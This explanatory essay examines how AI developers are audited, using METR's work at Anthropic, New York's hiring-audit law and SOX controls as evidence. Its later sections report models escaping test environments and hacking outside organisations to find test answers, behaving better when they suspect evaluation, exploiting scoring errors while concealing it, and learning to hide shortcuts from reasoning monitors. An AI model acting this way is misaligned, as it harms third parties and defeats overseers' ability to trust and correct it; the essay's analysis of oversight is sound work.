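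METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The survey had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. More broadly, METR objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

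METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

METR published two versions of its review of Anthropic's report. The original assessed the report as METR received it, and the updated one took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public version. METR told readers to prefer the original, and both versions list the differences between them. That was a good choice, because companies often correct a draft before an auditor's findings come out, and a reader who sees only the corrected text can't tell how much the auditor had to fix. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also notes that Anthropic's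 report relied substantially on unpublished evidence. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work but did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

An auditor of controls could have confirmed that Anthropic ran its survey and published its report, and might have caught the miscounted answer. But checking controls would not have shown whether the survey supported the conclusion, and the safety of the decision to keep using the model depended on that. METR's review is therefore good evidence that auditing a company's claims can find faults that checking its procedures would miss. However, METR worked from documents and its own tests, without an office inside the company.

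### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive this access. The company reasoned that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, but that outsiders can study the material and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees had company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic could still require some redactions.

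Brundage and colleagues list embedding outside staff in a company among the simpler ways to monitor it continuously, and note that American regulators already do this at the largest banks and at nuclear power plants. Those regulators have legal powers, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

Embedding differs a good deal from reviewing a finished document. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report of August 2026, and they called the review "relatively lightweight". They agreed to it before the October announcement, on older terms that let Anthropic veto publication, though the company removed nothing.

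In its larger project that autumn, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff between 12 August and 29 October and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes training metrics, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models.

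METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The public evidence comes from an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Someone with only the public data could therefore defend a much smaller speed-up than METR's, and part of the case for "about twice" depends on evidence that outsiders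 cannot see.

METR's explanation of the speed-up is less certain than the speed-up itself. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic's staff had no agreed figure, and one thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR sensibly gave this very little weight, since an engineer who writes an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the result.

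METR's access also let it compare what Anthropic told the public with what it had written privately. According to Brinsa, Anthropic said in the public version of its August risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that calling this "roughly two" would have been more informative than calling it less than two.

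An auditor who checked the public sentence against that figure would have passed it, because 1.97 is less than 2. METR objected that the public wording was less informative than it could have been, and only someone who had seen the private figures could have raised that objection. The gap was small, and Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high is a partial defence. Still, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold, although METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

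The weakness of the November assessment is that nobody else can check much of it. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR reported that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Brinsa reports that METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check.

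So the assessment lacks the main strength of a narrow audit, which is that a second person can repeat the count. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are, but they can't judge the evidence that was left out. Negotiations over what evaluators may publish are also relevant to their independence.

METR's assessment looks like AAL-2 work in its length and its use of internal records, but it fell short of that level in its access to the models, and it covered only one subject. It measured the pace of Anthropic's research, not how the company decides what to do about that pace. Supporters of auditing decisions can cite the assessment as proof that outsiders working inside a developer find things that other outsiders miss. They have much less evidence so far that such outsiders can audit the decisions themselves.

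### Cost, secrecy and the shortage of auditors

Deep audits cost more than ordinary ones. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. They respond that the audit level should match the danger, and that automation could lower costs, though auditors may need to spend the savings on more computing power.

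Audits would cost these companies little relative to their revenue. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum to meet the revenue test in Illinois, would spend 0.2% of it on a $1 million audit. The paper gives more weight to the risk that careful companies will pay for audits while careless ones avoid them. It recommends that governments counter this by requiring audits of the AI systems they buy, and discusses a wider legal duty as a further step.

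Secrecy is a stronger objection, because an auditor with deep access could leak the company's secrets. Brundage and colleagues answer that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire to break in. Auditors can read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises, and a company can divide its secrets among several auditors so that none sees everything. Software that lets an outsider test a model without exposing either side's secrets would help further, but trials involving Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have covered only small systems not used in production.

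Break-ins at auditors are a real danger. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March, and in May tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. The second attempt failed, and METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either case, but it called both incidents near-misses. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so a successful break-in could hurt several competitors at once.

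Protecting secrets also limits what the public can read. The paper proposes giving the full report to the company's board, relevant executives and in some cases regulators, and publishing a summary that the auditor certifies as fair. Disputes over redactions would go to arbitration. The paper also calls for an official body to inspect auditors' work, perhaps by having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. If such a body had existed in November, it could have tested METR's unpublished evidence. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the assessment at all, but wants Congress to subpoena the full version.

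The shortage of qualified people seems the hardest of these problems to solve soon. An AAL-2 team needs to understand AI testing, computer security and corporate governance, and sometimes biology as well. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole audit, and that the field create an accreditation scheme and train academics to do some of the work. Recent employees of a developer could help with narrow technical tasks without leading the audit.

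These are reasonable plans, but training and accreditation take time. METR spent roughly 27 person-weeks on a single question at one developer, and all six companies in the White House accord are due to hire an auditor by 31 December. The authors warn that demanding more than auditors can deliver encourages them to cut corners. For the next year or so, a few AAL-2 audits of the most advanced developers seem more realistic than good audits of every developer.

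Having more auditors would not settle what criteria they should use. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing for herself, doubts that the field is ready for the word "audit". She considers auditing a valuable role for outsiders, but points out that companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that can be cleanly verified or refuted, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Brundage and colleagues agree that nobody has yet written detailed enough criteria for frontier AI, and treat writing them as part of the work ahead.

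## The case that audits reassure more than they inform

Sceptics think a company can learn to satisfy its auditors without becoming much safer, and that the public will take the clean report as evidence of safety anyway. So they are less sure than supporters of narrow or deep audits that readers learn something worth knowing from a competent audit. Their view doesn't assume that auditors are dishonest, though they often add that the audited company pays for the audit.

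### Checks on checks

Michael Power gave the best-known version of the argument in *The Audit Society* (1997). Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, had watched auditing spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. He argued that people had come to expect more from audits than they can deliver.

An outside auditor cannot watch every operation in a hospital and might not recognise a bad one, so the auditor examines the hospital's own arrangements for catching bad operations, such as error reports and review meetings. Power called this the control of control. It costs much less than examining the surgery itself, but patients may read the auditor's opinion of the arrangements as an opinion of the surgeons.

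The organisation also changes to suit the auditor. It writes procedures, appoints people to keep records and chooses targets it can count. Sometimes the record-keepers form a separate unit whose paperwork has little effect on anyone else. In other cases the paperwork dominates other people's work too, and staff come to prefer tasks that leave a good record.

Audits could easily skew how an AI developer's safety team spends its time. Running a named test produces a dated report for the auditor, whereas an afternoon of trying odd attacks on the model without success produces almost nothing to show. Managers who want a clean audit have a reason to move hours from the odd attacks to the named tests, even if the odd attacks are more likely to reveal a new danger.

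The White House accord comes close to Power's description, since three of its four layers check the controls or oversee the people who check them. Only the remaining layer, the controls themselves, applies directly to a model, unless the company chooses an outsider who also tests models.

Power's argument is weaker where an organisation kept poor records to begin with. Verma and colleagues described AI developers who treat documentation as optional, and becoming auditable would probably help such companies. The argument is also hard to test. Power noticed that when an audit misses a disaster, people blame the particular auditor and ask for better audits, so no failure counts against auditing itself. But a sceptic who dismisses every clean report as a ritual can be just as hard to refute. Testing either view requires comparing what audits reported with what was actually there.

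### Audit-washing

In a 2022 report for the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu warned of a similar problem in AI, which they called audit-washing. According to Computer Weekly's *AI accountability held back by ‘audit-washing’ practices*, they argued that a poor audit is at best meaningless and at worst diverts attention from the harm it should have reduced, or even excuses it.

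Goodman and Tréhu thought many audits in the technology industry gave false assurance, either because companies assessed themselves or because outsiders judged them by the companies' own goals. An audit of an AI developer against its own safety framework would be the second kind. Goodman and Tréhu preferred common standards but, where people could not agree on any, wanted standards that were "at minimum well-articulated". A detailed public framework could meet that requirement. They were also uneasy about auditors who propose their own standards, as the certifier and insurer AIUC does with AIUC-1.

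In September 2026, the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights nonprofit, gave a similar warning about the many new proposals for outside assessment of AI. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* says a badly built assessment system could overlook the most important ways AI causes harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people".

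Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote the article, had explained part of the problem the year before in a talk, *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (Bogen, 2025), where she arranged assessments by how specific they are. A very specific assessment checks a single number or commitment and can end in a clear yes or no, but it will not find a danger that nobody thought to define. A broad exploration might find one, but it gives no simple result to compare between companies. Bogen also warned that developers sometimes call a finding interesting and carry on regardless, so she wanted people to decide beforehand what would follow from each possible result. She still supports outside audits, which she called "something we definitely need".

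### New York's hiring audits

Bogen's talk and the center's article both use the example of a New York City law on hiring software that took effect in July 2023. The law, *Local Law 144 of 2021*, requires an independent auditor to test whether a hiring tool has a "disparate impact" on applicants of different sexes and races. Employers must get a new audit every year, post a summary online and tell applicants about the tool. The *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* bars anyone from auditing a tool if they helped to build, sell or use it, or if they have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor.

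The main result of each audit is an impact ratio, which is the tool's selection rate for one group divided by its rate for the group it selects most often. If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. The New York law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could post a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

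For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, as a job seeker might, for up to half an hour each. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. The city takes this to mean that the employer relies on the tool alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software while only one of them needs an audit, and each employer decides for itself whether it needs one. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has no such tool, or has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23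 said the law did not apply to them.

The same freedom makes the published audits hard to interpret. They contained 386 impact ratios, of which only nine were below 0.8. Yet in a companion study, auditors said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fell below that line. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Before the students began their search, one employer had taken down a report that showed low ratios for two groups.

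*Null Compliance* could not prove that employers were hiding bad results, but employers had good reason to hide them. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or about $550,000 a year, and a discrimination case built on a published ratio could cost far more. If employers posted mostly the audits they liked, a job seeker who read all of them would get too favourable a picture of hiring software, even if every auditor had done honest work.

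*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger collection of 116 audits from 44 reports posted up to November 2024. It found that 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This figure counts audits, each of which can contain many ratios, so it contradicts the earlier one less sharply than it seems to. Still, many employers published unflattering numbers, which is more candour than a thorough sceptic would expect.

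A more serious problem is that the reported ratios can be far from the true ones. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the ratios. Suppose that 50 more women had applied in the example above without stating their sex. The audit would still report a ratio of 0.8, but the true ratio would be 0.53 if the tool rejected all of them (40 women selected out of 150) and 1.2 if it selected all of them (90 out of 150).

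Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed the same mix of groups as among the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

Some audits contained hardly any evidence. The rules allow auditors to use test data when there are too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports did so. In some of these, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores tend to be similar for every group, regardless of how the real tool scores people. The rules also let auditors pool data from several employers, so an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants.

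Auditors and vendors still drew confident conclusions from some of these audits. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published case of that auditor failing a tool. A vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases".

It is less clear how many people found any of this reassuring. Even after an hour's training, the Cornell students described the search for reports as difficult and frustrating, and job seekers who never find a report can't take much comfort from it. Gerchick and colleagues quote early news stories saying that employers would have to prove their software was free of racial and gender bias, and those stories probably reached more people than the audits did. So New York offers strong evidence that audits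 can inform badly, but weaker evidence that they reassured the public.

### How the city checked the audits

Enforcement fell to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told a city council committee that her department was not expert in AI or discrimination, and that the previous administration had given it no new resources for enforcement. She also reported few complaints.

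In December 2025, the State Comptroller, New York's chief auditor of government bodies, partly explained the lack of complaints. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, which Timko and Schmidt wrote for DCI Consulting Group, a seller of these bias audits.

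The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, in matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and the public posting. Several of these may have come from the same company, but anyone who relied on the department's review would still have thought almost everything was in order. This is a strong illustration of Power's argument, because the department was checking the quality of other checks and missed most of the potential violations that a more careful review found.

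All 32 companies had published audits, so the review left out employers that had posted nothing. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better reviews of audits. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to look for violations without waiting for a complaint, or to fully investigate the violations the Comptroller had identified.

Its attitude may have changed since then. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* advised companies to expect more aggressive enforcement under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has more money and staff and has shown an early interest in algorithmic decisions. If employers start posting better audits as a result, that would be evidence against the sceptics.

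### Clean control reports before restatements

New York's auditors worked under a new law with few standards. Auditing has a much better chance of working in US financial reporting, where the standards are detailed, inspectors review the auditors' files and investors can sue. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, managers of listed companies must report each year on whether their controls over financial reporting work. They must also disclose any material weakness, a flaw serious enough to leave a reasonable possibility that a significant error will get into the accounts. At larger companies, the outside auditor also gives an opinion on the controls.

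*How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2012) examined companies that had to restate their accounts because of errors that came from weak controls. The study checked what each company had reported about its controls while the accounts were wrong. Only about a third had disclosed a weakness at the time, and the share fell over the years of the study. Disclosure was less likely at large companies, at those that needed to raise outside capital and at clients of the biggest audit firms. It was more likely where the auditor had put in more effort.

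Hindsight makes the record look somewhat worse than it was. Once a company has restated its accounts, it is hard to argue that its controls were sound, and some of the weaknesses would have been difficult to see beforehand. The study also started from known failures, so it cannot show how often a clean report is right.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two questions differ. Suppose 50 of 1,000 companies have a weakness that will lead to a restatement, and 17 of those 50 disclose it, in line with Rice and Weber's finding. Suppose also 50 of the other 950 disclose a weakness but never restate.

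| Control report | Later restate | Never restate | Share that restate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discloses a weakness | 17 | 50 | 25% |
| Clean | 33 | 900 | 3.5% |
| All companies | 50 | 950 | 5% |

An investor who knew only that a company was one of the 1,000 would put its risk of restating at 5%. A clean report lowers that risk only to 3.5%, even though more than 96% of clean reports come from companies that never restate. A disclosed weakness raises the 5% risk fivefold. With numbers like these, the sceptics are right that clean reports tell investors little, but wrong about audits as a whole, because unfavourable reports are very informative.

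Companies have little reason to produce unfavourable reports, though. Rice, Weber and Wu (2015) found in *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* that, after restatements, shareholder lawsuits and changes of managers and auditors were more common at companies that had disclosed their weaknesses than at those that had not. One likely reason is that managers who have disclosed a weakness can't easily claim later that they didn't know about it. New York's employers were in a similar position, since posting a bad ratio could expose them to a lawsuit, while posting nothing was rarely penalised.

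### Weak mandates and poor audits

Defenders of auditing reply that this evidence is about bad laws and bad audits, and that the cure is better ones. Groves (2024), a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute, makes this reply in *Code & conduct*, even though she concluded from interviews with auditors and other experts that New York's law had "resoundingly failed" to create auditing that made hiring fairer. She blames a definition that employers could exploit, weak enforcement, auditors' trouble in getting data, and the lack of any duty to stop using a biased tool.

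Even so, Groves urges governments to require independent audits of AI. The law gave auditors a standard test, and they told her that it had led some companies to adopt wider safeguards. One interviewee compared the law to a first pancake, which is always bad but which the later ones depend on.

The European audits of online platforms, most of which ended in a negative overall opinion, support this reply. Platforms could not avoid an audit by deciding that the law didn't cover their software, because the regulator makes that decision, and they could not withhold a bad result. A stronger mandate does seem to make more bad results public, at least for duties as concrete as answering complaints on time.

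The restatements are harder for defenders to explain. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is about as strong a mandate as auditing has ever had, with criminal penalties for executives who knowingly certify false accounts. Yet most of the companies in Rice and Weber's sample failed to disclose their weaknesses. Better audits would have helped, given the finding on auditors' effort. But if a regime this demanding misses so much, defenders can't blame the problem entirely on the poor drafting of New York's law.

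On this evidence, the sceptics have a good case that clean reports reassure more than they inform when companies choose what to submit or publish. They have not shown that auditing is only a ritual, and the many unfavourable audit opinions in Europe are hard to reconcile with that claim.

The Illinois law avoids the worst loophole in New York's, because its thresholds for revenue and computing power leave companies less room to argue about whether the law covers them than the phrase "substantially assists" does. But developers have similar freedom when they write their own frameworks, and they can withdraw from the White House accord.

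Defenders of audits could make their case easier to test by saying in advance what a good audit regime should achieve. After each serious incident at an AI developer, someone could check whether the last audit report covered the control that failed, and what it concluded. Rice and Weber could do this for financial reporting because companies had to publish both their control reports and their restatements. Audit reports will start to become available in Illinois after the state's requirement takes effect in 2028, but a fair test will also need a reliable public record of incidents, including those at developers whose audits were clean.

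## Whether a finding holds outside the audited scope

An audit report covers certain models, systems and dates, and AI developers change what they run every few weeks. Auditors who examine only controls think stating the scope clearly is enough, because readers can then see what the auditor left out. People who want audits of the whole company reply that the audit may leave out the most dangerous thing because nobody thought to include it. Sceptics expect readers to apply the finding to everything the company does, however carefully the auditor words the scope.

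### How an AI system leaves the scope

Take the release gate again, and suppose an auditor found that it operated on all eight releases in a year.

A new version of the model is the most obvious case that falls outside the audited scope. As the sampling arithmetic showed, eight good releases are weak evidence about the ninth, and some new versions never reach the release gate. Developers can retrain a model, loosen a filter or rewrite the model's standing instructions without changing its name. If the policy counts only a new name as a release, nobody has to rerun the tests, and the log records no lapse.

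A company can also keep the same model but give it a new tool or permission. Suppose staff tested a model that could only answer questions, and a product team later connected it to customers' email and let it send messages. The old test scores are still accurate, but they are poor evidence of how the model will behave with access to email.

Use inside the company escapes the gate too, because the gate controls only release.

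An audit can also exclude suppliers. A developer might pay another firm to run some of the gate's tests on that firm's own machines. In a SOC 2 report, the developer can "carve out" this supplier, so that the description mentions it but the auditor does not test its controls. The report discloses the carve-out, but a reader who skips that paragraph may assume that the auditor tested the supplier's controls too.

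The hardest case is a risk left out of the criteria, because an audit can miss it even if the system has not changed. The gate's tests might cover biological weapons and hacking skill, but not whether a model that is stuck on a hacking test will attack strangers to find the answer. An auditor who compared the listed tests with those that staff ran would find that all of them had been done.

### The 2026 incidents

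In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during similar tests. The security firm Irregular had built the test environment, which should have had no internet connection but did. Meta had hired Irregular too, and ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) reports that a Meta model reached an outside service because of the same fault.

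An audit limited to the released products would almost certainly have missed all of this. OpenAI and Anthropic had left off safeguards that protect their released models, to measure what the models could do without them. Anthropic believes that its released safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in such a test can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. An auditor could have tested the safeguards on the released products, found them sound and written an accurate clean report in the same month that models were attacking outsiders. The model mainly responsible at OpenAI was a research model that it never meant to release, so a release gate would not have applied.

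The gate requires staff to test for dangerous abilities, and the harm happened during tests of that kind. An auditor who confirmed that the tests took place would have counted the activity that caused the harm as compliance with the gate.

Defenders of narrow audits can answer that the auditor should have included the test environments. That would probably have worked at Irregular, where an auditor could have tried to open an outside web page from inside the environment. It is less clear that it would have worked at OpenAI. The models there had no direct connection, OpenAI had tested and validated the isolation, and the models got out through flaws that nobody knew about, so an auditor would probably have passed the environment.

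The same auditor might still have found another gap at OpenAI. The company monitored the written reasoning of many models in training and of most coding agents in internal use, but not of the models in these tests. Comparing a list of the company's AI workloads with a list of its monitors would have revealed this gap. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

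Ordinary audit methods could have caught much of this if the test environments had been in scope. Anthropic's experience suggests that management might not have included them. In April the company began a large security drive and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the drive missed "evaluations—and third-party evaluations above all". Managers who overlooked test environments in their own security drive would quite likely have left them out of a system description too. That favours auditing the whole company, but supporters of deep audits can't claim this case as a success either. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until Anthropic reread its records in July, so no auditor of any kind had told them.

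Checking every item on a list removes sampling error, but the check can still miss incidents if the list is incomplete. Anthropic's first search for incidents had this problem. It covered 141,006 test runs in which the company believed a model could have reached the internet. In August, Anthropic found a set of records that this review had left out, and a scan of them revealed a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million records. When it disclosed the fourth incident in September, it reported that this wider search had found no other case as severe.

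Anthropic has since asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to check before each test that the environment is sealed and the task can be solved. It also asked them to tell the model what is off limits and to monitor each run as it happens. An auditor could test each of these practices.

Like an audit, a law can leave relevant incidents outside its scope. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July by two members of Congress who cited the Hugging Face incident as an example of the danger. The bill would require large developers to report certain serious events, but only those that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". That wording seems to exclude the Hugging Face incident, because the models carried out the attack during a structured test.

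### What different kinds of access support

What an auditor can find depends on access as well as scope. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access, where auditors can only send queries and read the answers, from white-box access, where they can examine and retrain the model itself. It also describes "outside-the-box" access to the company's code, data, documents and own test results. Here is how the three types of access differ for the release gate, with deployment logs added to the company's records.

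| Access | What the auditor can do | What a clean result supports | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Try prompts by hand or with software | The version tested did not fail on the prompts tried | Other prompts may work, or a filter may be hiding a dangerous ability |
| Model internals | Use the model's own calculations to search for weaknesses; retrain it to bring out dormant abilities | Stronger evidence that the model lacks a named ability | The company may serve another version or connect the model to new tools |
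| Company records | Read training data, test results and deployment logs | Staff ran the named tests on the version they released | Nobody may have recorded, or thought to test, the behaviour that matters |

An auditor who can only query a system cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it. In many cases this makes no difference to customers, who always get both, but it matters a great deal if the company runs the model in-house without the filter, as the developers did in 2026. Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer who knows the auditor's questions can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

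A later experiment supports them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that aim, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the aim, but the team that could only query the model did not. The experiment was small, with one model and four teams, and it can't show whether the weights or the data mattered more because the successful teams had both.

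Anthropic's investigation of its own incidents is a more practical example. In July the company wrote that Claude had believed the real systems were part of a simulation, a claim based mainly on statements in Claude's written reasoning. Investigators then restarted the model Claude Mythos 5 from points partway through the record and changed the evidence in front of it. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change the model's behavior until the evidence was unambiguous, at which point it stood down. By September, Anthropic had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. Its examination of the model's internal activity supported the same conclusion, but only weakly. Even an auditor with full access to a model can't determine its beliefs directly from its internal activity.

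### Whether customers get the audited model

Customers may not be using the same model that the auditor examined. Companies have ordinary reasons to switch. A compressed copy costs less to run, and a busy service may send easy questions to a smaller model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a check that needs only queries. The auditor sends the same prompts repeatedly to the public service and to a reference copy, then uses a statistical test to judge whether both sets of answers could have come from the same model. They tried it on 31 commercial services running Llama models, whose weights Meta publishes, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's version.

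Compression or a changed setting can cause such a difference, so it need not be sinister or dangerous. The method also requires a reference copy, which only the developer can supply if the model is secret. Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that tests based on answers alone work poorly when a provider uses a lightly compressed copy or switches models for only some requests. A provider that recognised the auditor's account could also use the right model for that account every time.

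With company records, the auditor can make a simpler check by comparing a digital fingerprint of the weights that staff tested with one of the weights on the machines that serve customers. Cai and colleagues also look at hardware that can certify which model it is running, so that the auditor needn't take the company's word. For a release gate, the safety lead could sign the fingerprint instead of the model's name, which would stop anyone from replacing the model under an old signature. The fingerprint should also cover the standing instructions and surrounding software, because OpenAI's hundredfold difference came from those.

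### Why test results may not carry over to use

Even when testers audit the right copy of a model, it can behave differently in use, partly because they can't test every situation. Anthropic ran hacking tests before its releases, but it had never given a model an exercise that had mixed signs of simulation and reality and no solution within the permitted bounds. In 2026 its models encountered that situation by accident and misbehaved. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release auditing did not warn of misbehaviour this severe, and says that building tests representative of how a model behaves in use is an open research problem.

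Models can also recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models transcripts from both tests and real use and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

Recognising a test matters because it changed the behaviour of at least one model. Upstox, an Indian stockbroker with a news page, reports that Anthropic found a "moderate effect" in Claude Opus 4.6, which generally complied more with safety expectations when it suspected a test. Anthropic did not think this had hidden any important problem, because it had also examined the model's internals and watched it in pilot use. That is a reasonable defence, but an auditor who could only query the model would have neither kind of evidence.

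In the 2026 incidents, models made the opposite mistake and treated the real world as a test. Anthropic later built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, misbehaved in roughly 30%, and only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. The newer models might hold back if they thought the harm was real, but Mythos 5 had written that it was in a simulation while it was attacking real companies. An auditor cannot tell from the simulation which newer model would make the same mistake, and Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply to the real world.

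Reading the reasoning that a model writes before it acts may not let auditors avoid this problem, because training can easily make that reasoning unreliable as evidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The model learned to discuss shortcuts less without learning to take fewer of them.

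Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) for a small run that put a penalty on the model's written reasoning and was not part of any product. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the use of related words, fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. Open discussion stayed about level in a comparable run without the penalty, so the penalty is the likely cause of the drop.

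An auditor who compared the model's written admissions before and after this training would have reported an improvement. Finding the mistake requires training records. Anthropic found that it had made the same mistake as Google in a fraction of its own runs, where several faulty settings caused accidental training on written reasoning. Written reasoning can mislead even without such an error. When Anthropic tried a new monitor of this kind on the Mythos 5 incident, the model's insistence that everything was simulated led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring.

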